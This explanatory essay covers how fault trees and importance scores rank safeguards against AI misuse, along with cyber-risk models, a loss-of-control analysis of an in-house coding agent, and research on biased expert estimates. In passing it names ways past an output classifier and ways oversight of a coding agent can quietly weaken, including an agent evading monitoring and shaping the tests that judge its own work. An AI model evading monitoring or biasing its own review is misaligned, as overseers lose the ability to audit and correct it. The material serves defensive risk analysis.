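Detailed models also take more work. The companion study applies the method to cyberattacks, and its model of ransomware against small companies has ten quantities. Murray and colleagues asked about each quantity at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Each estimate needed a best guess, a range and a level of confidence.

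In the same study, nine cybersecurity experts gave widely varying estimates of how much AI would help intruders move from one machine to others inside a company's network. Intruders can do this by tricking employees, where even a modest AI might help, or by exploiting software flaws, where only a strong one would. The experts found it hard to average over the two methods in one broad estimate. Asking about each separately might have helped, but the study did not test this.

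### Five rules for when to split a step

Murray and colleagues use five rules of thumb to keep their models from becoming too complicated. The rules are meant to produce good estimates, but each one also affects how safeguards rank. An attacker succeeds at a step exactly when the defences there fail, so the importance scores can be calculated as before.

**One rule is to split events until an expert can estimate each step and the model captures every way AI could help with it.** In the four-safeguard example, a developer could have many test results for the output classifier and none for weight theft. An expert might then estimate the classifier's failure probability as a whole but divide the theft into a breach and an undetected removal. Weight theft's RAW of 100 would be replaced by RAWs of 10.6 and 4.6 for the two steps, while the classifier's would stay at 6.4. The rule can therefore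 lower the RAW of the defences that people know least about.

Risk models should avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path, because such steps make safeguards that attackers can work around look more effective than they are. Ransomware gangs often encrypt a victim's files and also threaten to publish stolen data. A victim with good backups can restore the files, but the Clop gang, once known for using both tactics, increasingly relies on the stolen data alone. Suppose encryption locks the victim out 80 per cent of the time, and a gang whose encryption fails is half as likely to be paid as one whose encryption works. Backups that cut the 80 per cent to 40 lower the gang's chance of being paid by 22 per cent. In a model where the attack ends if encryption fails, the reduction appears to be 50 per cent.

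The method does include one kind of branching, a CHOICE gate, for cases where the attacker can use only one of several alternatives. For example, an intruder might send data out through hidden network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick. Suppose attackers choose each method half the time, and hidden traffic succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the USB stick 40 per cent, for an overall success rate of 50 per cent. Blocking the hidden traffic cuts the overall rate to 20 per cent if the attackers who would have used it give up, but only to 40 per cent if they switch to the USB stick. The estimated reduction in risk is therefore 60 per cent or 20 per cent, depending on what the analyst assumes about switching.

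If a fault tree leaves out steps that help the attacker but are not necessary, safeguards against those steps get no score. Suppose half of all malicious users rehearse on a similar classifier that they run themselves, and the developer's classifier then fails against them 15 per cent of the time instead of 5. Its average failure probability is 10 per cent. Preventing the rehearsals would cut that to 5 per cent, which would reduce risk as much as any other way of halving it, but the measure would get no score because the tree has no event for rehearsal.

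One rule for limiting detail is to leave out steps that can fail only in ways an earlier step already covers. This prevents double counting, but it attributes the whole effect to the step that stays in the model. In some of the cyber models, Murray and colleagues leave out the attacker's efforts to avoid detection, or set their probability of success at 100 per cent, because the probabilities of other steps already reflect them. A step that always succeeds has a RAW of 1, the same as a safeguard that does nothing. Detection software can therefore look useless in a ranking of steps even if it is the main reason several other steps fail.

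A step is better left whole if choosing its parts would introduce more error than a broad estimate. Murray and colleagues say this is usually the case when data exist on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers do it. This resembles the advice to stop at "valve failure" when the only records are for whole valves. A step left whole keeps its high RAW, but safeguards that block only one method within it disappear from the ranking. For state hackers, the cyber study favours keeping "initial access" as a single step because their methods vary and are often unknown. Training staff to recognise phishing could therefore have a score in a model of criminals but not in a model of state hackers.

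### What the cyber models rank

Security analysts often use attack trees, which work back from an attacker's goal much as fault trees work back from a top event. Murray and colleagues decided against them for the cyber models because an attack tree describes a particular network, and no single network represents all the targets. Data on particular setups are also sparse, and a full tree might need more expert estimates than anyone could collect. They chose a simpler structure, a chain of ATT&CK tactics in which the attacker has to succeed at every step. ATT&CK had 14 tactics, so no chain has more than 14 steps, although some tactics contain alternative techniques.

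In fault tree terms, such a chain is one AND gate with one minimal cut set. Every step therefore has an FV of 1, whatever the estimated probabilities. A step's RAW is one divided by its probability of success, so the steps that are hardest for the attacker have the highest RAW. These are the bottlenecks that Murray and colleagues hope to find. The illustrative attack below has four steps, and the rows in italics show the effect of splitting the first one.

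| Step | Success without AI | Success with AI | RAW with AI | Share of AI uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 46% |
| *Find a weak server* | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 22% |
| *Exploit it* | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.2 | 24% |
| Gain administrator rights | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 27% |
| Spread through the network | 0.45 | 0.675 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Encrypt the files | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0% |

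When the attack is modelled in four steps, the bottleneck is breaking in, but it becomes spreading through the network if the first step is split. Defining bottlenecks by resource use has the same weakness. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose framework the SaferAI paper discusses, count a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 per cent of the attack's total resources. A step that takes 14 per cent no longer counts if an analyst divides it into two steps of 7 per cent each.

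The order of the steps also affects which one looks hardest. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the probability of success at each step given success at the previous one, and the steps need not be in the order of the attack. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 40 would get malicious code running, 30 would avoid detection, and 20 would do both. The overall probability is 0.20 in either order, but the step placed first has the lower probability. The probabilities are 0.40 and 0.50 if running the code comes first, and 0.30 and 0.67 if avoiding detection does.

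The last column of the table shows the cyber study's score for AI's contribution, a Shapley value, which divides a total among the factors that jointly produced it. In a chain, each step's share is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which AI multiplies its chance of success. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the shares of the two halves of breaking in add up to the original 46 per cent, and the other steps keep their shares. But each half ranks below steps that breaking in outranked as a single step. The shares can also change if AI helps with one half of a step and hinders the other, because the study divides by the sum of the shares' absolute values. The proportional DIM, by contrast, changed even in total, rising from 27 to 43 per cent when the analyst split refusal training.

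In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm in the models is higher with the AI systems available in late 2025 than without AI. Expected harm is lower with AI for espionage by a leading state and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to their method of estimation. Human experts estimated AI's effect only for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate several cybersecurity experts. The language model often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which pulled some averages down.

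None of the four main quantities drives the increase in every scenario. The study's summary lists running malicious code, getting in, and causing the final damage as the tactics AI helps most, and the detailed results add moving through the network and gaining higher privileges. The pattern varies between scenarios. The study gives a tactic a share of zero wherever a model leaves it out, so a tactic that the modellers often omit to avoid double counting will look less important across the nine models.

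The study's findings about bottlenecks come mostly from the language model's written reasoning, which often mentions a narrow obstacle that, once passed, would make attackers much more capable. For sabotage of a large power utility, the reasoning was that the AI of the time could not help meaningfully with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI that had mastered the benchmarks probably could. This is a plausible account of where a barrier lies, but it does not provide an importance score.

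Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures but consider the models useful for relative analysis, such as setting priorities. The four-step example is a reason to be cautious about relative analysis too.

### From attacker steps to safeguards

The cyber models rank attacker steps and the other quantities, but a developer has to choose between safeguards. To rank safeguards, someone has to decide which steps each one affects, and by how much. One safeguard may affect several steps, and these decisions can change the ranking even if everyone agrees on the steps and their probabilities.

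Suppose a developer can build one of two classifiers for the attack in the table. An exploit classifier would stop the AI from helping to write code that exploits software flaws. A network classifier would stop it from helping intruders operate inside a network they have already entered. AI doubles the chance of breaking in and multiplies the chances of gaining administrator rights and of spreading through the network by 1.5 each. The analyst assigns the network classifier to the last two steps, so a perfect version would cut the attack's chance of success by a factor of 2.25.

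If the analyst assigns the exploit classifier only to breaking in, it cuts success by a factor of 2 and ranks below the other classifier. But intruders often gain administrator rights by exploiting software flaws. If the analyst also assigns the exploit classifier to that step, it cuts success by a factor of 3 and ranks higher. The two classifiers then overlap, so the developer cannot multiply their effects. Together they would undo all of AI's help and cut success by a factor of 4.5, whereas multiplying 3 by 2.25 gives 6.75.

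Some safeguards act mainly outside the chain. Closing a malicious user's account, for example, may reduce the number of attempts without making any step harder. To compare account monitoring with a classifier, an analyst has to combine effects on the number of attempts with effects on the probability that each step succeeds, and it matters whether the estimates come from human experts or a language model. In the one scenario that both estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Relying on the language model could therefore make both AI's effect on the number of attempts and the value of closing accounts look smaller.

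### Doubts about complex models

The workshop participants were sceptical that current data justify more complex models. In many areas of AI risk the evidence is sparse, noisy or biased, and expert estimates may not reflect how attacks unfold. Jackson and colleagues warn that with such evidence, extra detail can create "a false sense of accuracy" and make results depend heavily on poorly grounded assumptions. They suggest that simpler models may give more stable results. The participants also saw value in combining many weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right.

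This is a strong argument about the size of the risk, but it applies less directly to rankings. Splitting alone moved weight theft between first and seventh place on FV, and better data would not remove that effect. A simpler model has fewer numbers to get wrong, but its builders still choose which steps to merge, and the model cannot help a developer choose between two safeguards that act within the same merged step.

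Jackson and colleagues recognise that a model's purpose affects what it must contain. They think a model for choosing the most effective mitigations has to represent accurately how each one reduces risk, while a model for deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold should be clearest around that threshold. They also point out that modellers choose the structure before they estimate anything and find it hard to revisit later. There is no consensus on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or something else suits a given AI risk.

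One proposal they describe avoids part of the problem of matching steps to safeguards by giving defences and other controls their own nodes in a Bayesian network. The network represents the wider system of causes in less operational detail and is meant for judging whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold. An analyst could in principle switch each control on and off and compare the results.

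The analyst would still have to decide which parts of the network each control affects, and the number of estimates can grow quickly. If an outcome depends on three safeguards that each either work or fail, the analyst needs eight probabilities, one for each combination. Six safeguards require 64. Assuming that some safeguards act independently reduces the number, but it reintroduces the assumption behind the AND gate.

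## The case against ranking safeguards from a single tree

Shared modelling rules and simpler models are meant to make a single tree more dependable, but some researchers doubt that one tree is enough. They propose comparing several models, choosing combinations of safeguards instead of scoring each one separately, or, for some harms, not using fault trees.

### Comparing several models

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at the 2026 workshop that AI risk modelling will need several models, and they treat this as an advantage. If models built on different assumptions give similar estimates, confidence in those estimates grows. If the estimates differ, the differences point to the structural assumptions that matter most. They suggest that agreement between models may matter more for decisions than accuracy. Two models could differ widely on expected annual damage and still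 rank interventions A, B and C in the same order.

For three of the trees in the four-safeguard example, the table shows how many percentage points a perfect version of each safeguard would take off the top-event probability.

| Safeguard made perfect | Original tree | Monitoring needs a flag | Approved accounts added | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.60 | 2.99 | 0.58 | 1.39 |
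| Output classifier | 0.60 | 2.99 | 0.58 | 1.39 |
| Account monitoring | 0.60 | 0 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Weight security | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Refusal training and the classifier rank above weight security in all three trees, so that ordering holds whichever tree is right. Monitoring ranks anywhere from first to last, depending on the tree. Before deciding how much to spend on it, the developer should find out whether the monitoring team can act without a flag from the classifier and how easily a malicious user could get an approved account.

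The averages are less informative. Monitoring ranks third on average but not in any of the three trees. The tree in which monitoring needs a flag has the highest top-event probability and accounts for about 70 per cent of refusal training's average risk reduction. A simple average of risk reductions therefore gives the most weight to the most pessimistic tree.

### Weighting the models

Bayesian model averaging replaces the equal weights with weights based on evidence:

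P(harm) = Σₖ P(harm | model k) × P(model k | data)

The last factor is the model's weight. The analyst gives each model an initial weight, multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and rescales the results to add up to one. Jackson and colleagues note that in weather forecasting this method has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unweighted forecasts.

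The method works well when there are many outcomes to learn from. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to the original tree and the tree in which monitoring needs a flag, then observes 100 determined attempts at misuse, all of which fail. That result has a probability of 0.37 under the original tree and 0.03 under the other, so the original tree's weight rises from 50 to 92 per cent.

Catastrophes provide far less evidence. If one model puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, ten years without a catastrophe would shift the weights on the two models only from 50–50 to 50.2–49.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that insurers can check flood models against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented.

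Even a long record of top events could not distinguish between two trees that predict the same total but rank the safeguards differently. The developer would need data on events inside the tree, such as how often monitoring catches users who have already got past the classifier. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model in this way. One source of data is uplift studies, which measure how much better novices perform a task with an AI model's help.

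Expert judgement can also supply the weights. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa, 2024) draws on a committee's advice on earthquake hazards, where experts legitimately interpret limited data in different ways. The committee wanted each study to represent the full range of interpretations the informed technical community could support, and to judge how credible each was. This keeps minority views in the calculation, but the weights are still just as hard to check against outcomes.

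### Models that share the same mistakes

Agreement between fault trees is weak evidence if their builders made the same choices. All three trees in the table omit the possibility that an employee copies the weights. Suppose this has a probability of 0.01 and better weight security would prevent it too. In the original tree, perfect weight security would then remove 1.4 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.6 for refusal training. All three trees currently rank these two safeguards in the same order, but adding this event would reverse the order in two of them.

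AI risk modellers share habits, such as assuming independence and covering only some scenarios. Some also use language models in place of human experts. Jackson and colleagues consider this potentially circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system the modellers are assessing. If several teams used language models this way, their estimates could agree because the models had learned from similar text.

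Jackson and colleagues also discuss building models from reusable parts, such as a common list of attacker steps. This would save work and make models easier to compare, but agreement between them would be less informative. Separately written computer programs turned out to share failures, and separately built risk models could too.

The workshop participants saw some appeal in a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which synthesises results from independently developed models. Independent teams are more likely to expose a shared assumption than one team producing variants of its own tree, but they can still miss the same pathway if they all read the same literature.

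### Choosing a combination of safeguards

Comparing models still leaves the developer with a ranking of individual safeguards. Youngblood (1998), in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases*, argues that a ranking is the wrong basis for deciding which parts of a facility its safety should rest on. The chosen parts have to protect the facility together, and the value of each depends on which others are chosen. A safety case is the argument that a facility is acceptably safe, and he calls it a misapplication of importance scores to treat the top of a ranked list as one.

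Suppose the developer can improve only two safeguards. Refusal training, the classifier and monitoring tie for first on FV, so the developer might choose refusal training and the classifier. Perfecting both would lower the probability no more than perfecting one, because either one closes the online route and neither affects weight theft. Perfecting refusal training and weight security instead would bring the probability to zero.

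A path set is a set of safeguards that prevents the top event if all of them work. Weight security forms a path set with any one of refusal training, the classifier, or monitoring. The advantage of improving a path set is smaller when the improvements are more realistic. Halving the failure probabilities of refusal training and the classifier lowers the top-event probability to 0.0055, while halving those of refusal training and weight security lowers it to 0.0050.

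A developer could also reach this choice by recalculating the scores after each decision. Once refusal training is perfect, weight theft's FV rises from 0.40 to 1. Youngblood says repeated recalculation might work but expects it to be arduous, though it takes only a minute in a tree with four safeguards.

Top event prevention analysis searches for suitable combinations directly. *Adapting Traditional Logic Modeling Techniques to Address Cyberattack* (Youngblood and Le Blanc, 2018) dates the method to the late 1980s, when its purpose was to choose which equipment at a facility needed special treatment. The analyst takes the minimal cut sets, works out which events to prevent to block each one, and combines those events into prevention sets that block every cut set. Because no safeguard is perfect, the analyst may require each prevention set to include at least two events from every cut set,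 which Youngblood and Le Blanc call Level 2 prevention.

The second layer matters in the example. If the classifier and monitoring fail while refusal training and weight security keep their present reliability, the top-event probability is 0.30. If only refusal training fails and the other three safeguards keep their present reliability, it is 0.024.

Weight theft cannot meet level 2 because its cut set contains only one event. The software that Youngblood and colleagues used on a nuclear plant model inserts a placeholder where a cut set has too few events to meet the required level. In one analysis it flagged 27 cut sets, and the team suggested checking whether the existing barriers for each were good enough.

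Blocking every cut set does not require estimating how likely an attack is. Youngblood and colleagues see this as an advantage for cyberattacks on nuclear plants, where such estimates are "controversial at best". They would prefer to judge each scenario by how hard it is for the attacker to bring about, but they do not yet have a better measure of difficulty than the number of protected layers.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed that the method may have advantages for defence in depth, the practice of relying on several layers of protection.

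Youngblood would still use importance scores to divide resources within a chosen set of safeguards, provided the analyst gives credit only to the safeguards in that set. If the developer relies on the classifier, monitoring and weight security, and the analyst assumes that refusal training fails, the FVs are 0.84 for the classifier, 0.84 for monitoring and 0.17 for weight security, compared with 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40 in the full tree.

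He also warns against dropping safeguards because their scores are low, since each score holds only if everything else in the model still works. Refusal training and monitoring have RAWs of 2.4 and 3.4, but switching off both multiplies the top-event probability by 10.4.

For readers who still want to score each item, *Risk significance and safety significance* (Youngblood, 2001) proposes "prevention worth", which is high if the path sets containing the item contribute significantly to preventing the top event. In the example, weight security belongs to all three of the smallest path sets, while each of the other safeguards belongs to only one.

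### How path sets depend on the tree

Splitting an event affects path sets less than it affects FV, but still affects them. Youngblood and Le Blanc consider a component that an attacker can corrupt either remotely or on site. Any combination that relies on it must protect it against both. Similarly, a set that relies on the output classifier must stop both the cipher trick and the fragment trick, though the classifier remains a candidate for inclusion.

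The split can still put the classifier at a disadvantage. Youngblood and Le Blanc say that if every preventive act took the same effort, an analyst could rank combinations by counting the acts. Because the classifier is split into two, the classifier and weight security would then count as three acts, compared with two for refusal training and weight security. Using the actual effort each safeguard takes would avoid this problem.

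Splitting a safeguard into steps can change whether a combination meets the standard. If the analyst divides weight theft into a breach and an undetected removal, its cut set contains two events and Level 2 becomes possible, even though the thief faces the same obstacles.

Missing pathways are a more serious problem. Once the tree includes approved accounts, refusal training and weight security no longer form a path set, because monitoring is the only safeguard against a malicious user with an approved account. Even if refusal training and weight security both worked perfectly, the top-event probability would be 0.006. Monitoring and weight security would still block every route in that tree, but not in the tree where monitoring depends on a flag.

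A developer could apply this method to several trees and look for a set of safeguards that works in all of them. Refusal training, monitoring and weight security together close every route in all three trees in the table, though this requires a third safeguard. The set might not close a pathway that all three trees omit.

Youngblood and colleagues suggest that analysts can describe success more completely than failure. Requiring a component to work covers every way it might fail, including ways nobody has listed. This helps with the employee who switches the safeguards off, because refusal training is not working if someone has disabled it, but not with approved accounts, where nothing has disabled the refusals.

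### Harms in which no part fails

For some harms, a list of failures may be a poor starting point. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an AI coding agent working inside the company that developed it. They define loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm.

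They set fault trees aside because these trace harm to failures of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, while control might be lost gradually without any part failing or any clear trigger. They also rejected step-by-step quantitative models like those used for cyberattacks, partly because tests of whether an AI model is inclined to cause loss of control are immature.

One method they used instead is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers that send instructions down and receive feedback from below. Finally, the analyst asks how each instruction could be unsafe, for example by being missing or too late, and what could cause that.

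In Carlucci and colleagues' model, a safety and security team oversees software engineers and an agent that both change the company's code. One unsafe action is the team shutting the agent down only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have seen the problem but taken too long to get approval, or the alert may have been waiting in a queue. The shutdown can come too late even when the monitor, the team and the shutdown command all work as designed.

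The related functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is used to study how ordinary variation in daily work can combine to cause harm. In the coding example, the same policies shape the engineers' work, the agent's permissions, code review and monitoring. Over months, exceptions to the permissions may pile up, staff may remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and reviewers may face more code with no more time. Because all the safeguards then weaken together, an analyst who put them under one AND gate and multiplied their original failure probabilities would underestimate the risk.

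Carlucci and colleagues found other ways for safeguards to weaken without a failure:

- The company upgrades the agent overnight, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and checks whether the two match, instead of judging the code independently.
- Tests and documentation written by the agent accumulate until its own biases shape the standard for judging its later work.

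They also applied a method meant for early design concepts to developers' published safety frameworks and to regulations. They found a named role with authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but none with authority to reduce it. They caution that companies may have assigned that authority without publishing it.

These findings are hypotheses about a generic company that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public documents. They have not confirmed that any of the problems occur in practice, and they used a language model to generate candidate scenarios. They expect that other analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards, so the results depend on the analyst's choices here too. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, which would be false of an agent that deliberately evaded monitoring.

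None of these methods produces a quantitative ranking. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately leave their hazards unranked because the data needed to estimate likelihood and severity are not public. They leave the ranking to analysts inside a company, who can see its incident histories and its reviewers' workload. Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the tools worth adapting to AI but argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. A developer with money for one improvement could not tell from such an analysis whether to speed up shutdowns or make code review more independent.

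Counting the hazards that each improvement addresses would not solve this, because an analyst could raise the count by splitting one hazard in two. A developer could instead add what STPA finds to a fault tree and estimate its probability. Suppose the 0.2 failure probability for account monitoring had covered only missed detections, and one in ten detected users gets the dangerous help before the account closes. Monitoring's failure probability would then be 0.28, and the top-event probability would rise from 0.0100 to 0.0124. The analyst would need the developer's records of how long closures take to get the one-in-ten figure.

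## Experiments on how people build fault trees and estimate their probabilities

Most of the calculations so far rest on the assumption that when an analyst redraws part of a tree, the new probabilities combine to give the same total as before. For AI harms, many of those probabilities come from experts, who may give different estimates when the same failure is drawn differently. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, and engineers have compared the results of several teams analysing the same plant.

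### The car that fails to start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) varied the structure of a tree for the event "a car fails to start". Their versions had four to eight main branches. One had seven: a weak battery, a faulty starting system, faulty ignition, a faulty fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Each main branch listed more specific causes.

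The participants included experienced garage mechanics and people with no special knowledge of cars. The mechanics imagined 100 cases in which a car won't start and estimated how many belonged to each main branch. If each case has one cause, the tree is a single OR gate whose inputs never occur together, and a branch's share of the cases is its FV. The study therefore tested judgments of importance as well as probability.

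Fischhoff and colleagues tested whether people notice omissions by giving one group of mechanics the full tree and another a tree missing three main branches. The second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems". That category grew by only about half as much as it should have, and the error was much larger among non-mechanics.

This makes the remaining branches look more important. Suppose the full-tree group assigns 40 of 100 cases to the three branches missing from the pruned tree, 8 to "all other problems" and 52 to the other three named branches. In the pruned tree, "all other problems" should rise to 48. If it rises only half as far, to 28, the other 20 cases go to the three remaining named branches, raising their total from 52 to 72. On average, those branches then look nearly 40 per cent more important.

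The mechanics' answers suggest that experts asked to estimate the leak term, which stands for every cause the analyst left out, would put it too low. Asking them would still be better than setting it to zero.

The study compared groups with each other, so it shows that their answers were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the real causes of breakdowns.

Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. Presenting one branch as two had a clearer effect and led people to judge it more important.

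The last result conflicts with the arithmetic. When an analyst splits a failure with an OR gate and keeps its total probability the same, the parts divide its FV between them. For example, a branch that causes 20 per cent of breakdowns becomes two that cause 10 per cent each. People might instead give each one 13 per cent. Each part would then still look less important than the original branch, but together they would look more important.

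### Explanations for the effect

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people assign too little probability to "all other problems". The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which category a cause belongs in (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was, and separately watched people generate causes and sort them into categories. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood and that ambiguity can add to the problem.

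If availability is the main cause, warning experts that a tree may be incomplete won't help much, because they still have to think of what is missing.

In the same year, Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a more general account. On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A happens and not B is

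P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If a description is "unpacked" into separate possibilities, their combined support is at least as great as the original description's, and usually greater.

Suppose an expert's support for "the output classifier fails" is 1 and support for "the classifier works" is 9. The judged failure probability is 1/10, or 0.10. If the question is reworded to name the cipher trick and the fragment trick, and support for the two together is 1.4, the judged probability rises to 1.4/10.4, or about 0.135. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If a list of the ways the classifier could catch an attack raised support for "works" from 9 to 12, the failure probability would fall to 1/13, or about 0.077.

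Tversky and Koehler reported experiments that confirmed the theory's main predictions. They also found that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by more when they estimate probabilities than when they estimate frequencies. A modeller might therefore get more consistent answers by asking how many of 1,000 attempts would get past a safeguard.

Added detail had only a small effect in the car study, although support theory seems to predict a larger one. This may be because the participants had to divide a fixed total among the branches. If detail raises support for every branch by about the same proportion, each branch's share hardly changes.

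Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue for another cause. They suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their estimates therefore depend on how many possibilities are listed, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. They argue that earlier explanations of the car study, including availability and ambiguity, cannot fully account for this effect.

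A later paper, *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, models the judgement as a mixture of underlying support and a prior belief that all the possibilities are equally likely. With n possibilities on the list and a weight w on equal shares, a simple version is

judged probability = (1 − w) × (probability the evidence supports) + w × (1/n)

In a car tree with seven branches and a weight of 0.3 on an even split across them, a branch that should get 20 per cent gets 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 14.3, or 18.3 per cent. If the analyst divides that branch into two equal halves, the tree has eight branches, and each half gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12.5, or 10.75 per cent. Together the halves get 21.5 per cent, although the evidence hasn't changed.

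The formula also gives a rough way to check whether equal shares could explain the mechanics' answers. Cutting the list from seven branches to four removes three equal shares of 14.3 per cent and raises the equal share for "all other problems" from 14.3 to 25 per cent, so the shortfall is 32 percentage points times w. The shortfall of 20 percentage points in the illustration above would require a w of about 0.6. That seems high for people who repair cars for a living, so availability and equal shares may both have contributed.

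A modeller who accepts the formula can use it to correct an estimate. Suppose an expert gives the same event 20 per cent on a list of eight possibilities and 23 per cent on a list of four. An equal share is 12.5 per cent on the first list and 25 per cent on the second, so the difference of 3 points is w × (25 − 12.5), and w is 0.24. Removing the weighted equal share from either answer and rescaling gives about 22 per cent. The correction assumes that w is the same for both lists, and two answers are not enough to test that.

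The wording of a question can suggest a list of possible outcomes. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* gives the example of asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week, which suggests two possibilities, hotter or not. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven. An expert who relies partly on assigning equal probabilities would start from 1/2 with the first wording and 1/7 with the second.

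### How much expertise helps

Expertise reduced these effects in several studies but did not remove them. The mechanics did better than the other participants. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased when a tree had missing branches, but still did not fully adjust. Fox and Clemen found that the tendency toward equal shares weakened with knowledge of the subject, although experts in decision analysis were also susceptible. *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, by Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, tested support theory on physicians using brief clinical cases. The physicians also discounted possibilities that the question did not name.

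Mechanics see many cars that won't start and usually find out why. Experts on AI misuse get much less feedback of this kind, and almost none in some areas, such as theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign state. The car study may therefore understate how much AI experts' estimates depend on how the fault tree is drawn. However, none of these experiments tested AI experts on AI harms, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

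### What the bias does to a ranking of safeguards

Splitting an event in an AI risk model divides its probability among the parts, and it can also change the expert's estimate of the total. Suppose an expert puts weight theft at 0.004, as in the original four-safeguard tree, and the analyst then asks separately about theft by outside hackers and by an insider. A consistent expert would give estimates that add up to about 0.004, such as 0.002 each. An expert who finds each kind of theft more plausible once it is named might give 0.003 each, or about 0.006 together.

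| FV | Theft judged as a whole | Split, same total | Split, higher judged total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, classifier and monitoring, each | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Weight theft, both routes together | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Theft by outsiders | – | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Theft by an insider | – | 0.20 | 0.25 |

After the split, weight security would drop in a ranking of basic events, because each route scores less than the whole did. In a ranking of whole safeguards, it would rise until it almost tied with the others. Grouped scores remove the arithmetical effect of a split but not the psychological one, because the higher estimates that splitting produced are already in the tree.

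The effect of a higher estimate also depends on the gate. Suppose the expert's estimate of the classifier's failure probability rises from 0.10 to 0.135 because the question named the two tricks. The classifier, refusal training and monitoring share an AND gate, so they stay tied, and the FV of each rises from 0.60 to 0.67. The FV of weight theft falls from 0.40 to 0.33, and the classifier's RAW falls from 6.4 to 5.3. Describing one online safeguard's weaknesses more vividly therefore makes the developer more inclined to spend money on any of the three.

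Murray and colleagues warn that splitting an event leaves out routes nobody lists, which makes the total too low. In the experiments, experts tended to overestimate the routes that were listed, which raises it, so the two errors can hide each other. In the earlier example, intruders get into a network 30 per cent of the time, while the model lists only phishing, at 15 per cent, and a flaw in a public server, at 10 per cent. If naming these routes raises the estimates to 18 and 12 per cent, the model's total is 27.8 per cent. That is close enough to the truth that a modeller who checked only the total against records of break-ins would find nothing wrong. But phishing would appear to be involved in 65 per cent of break-ins instead of 50 per cent, so training staff to recognise it would look more valuable than it is.

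Splitting an event into steps has a different effect. Each question is yes-or-no, so an expert who leans toward equal shares is pulled toward one half. Suppose the expert gives equal shares a weight of 0.1 and judges a theft whose probability should be 0.004. Judging the theft as a whole, the expert would estimate about 0.054. Judging the breach (0.04) and the undetected removal (0.1) separately, the expert would get 0.086 × 0.14, or about 0.012, which is still too high but much closer.

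Splitting an attack made up of easy steps makes the estimate worse. If five steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 77 per cent of the time. The same expert would estimate 75 per cent for the attack as a whole, but 90.5 per cent for each step, which multiplies out to 61 per cent.

The pull toward one half does not by itself reorder the steps within a chain. It lowers the RAW of a hard step and raises that of an easy one, but the harder of two steps still looks harder as long as the expert leans toward equal shares to the same degree in every answer. The order is less reliable when the modeller asks about some failures in yes-or-no questions and lists others together in a single question.

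### Several teams and one plant

In laboratory studies, experimenters fix the tree or change it deliberately, but in practice analysts draw their own. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, ran a series of reliability benchmark exercises to see how much analysts' results would differ. Teams from several countries analysed the same nuclear plant systems, and later exercises concentrated on common-cause failures and human error. The teams' results differed widely, in part because they built different models and chose different data.

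A later European project, ASSURANCE, did the same for chemical plants. Seven teams each analyzed the risks of the same ammonia storage facility, and the Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory compared the results. The teams gave very different frequencies for the same accidents. Ranking the accidents by a probabilistic method could also lead to completely different conclusions from ranking them by a deterministic one, which assesses an accident's severity but not its likelihood. Even so, the teams that used a probabilistic method largely agreed on the ranking.

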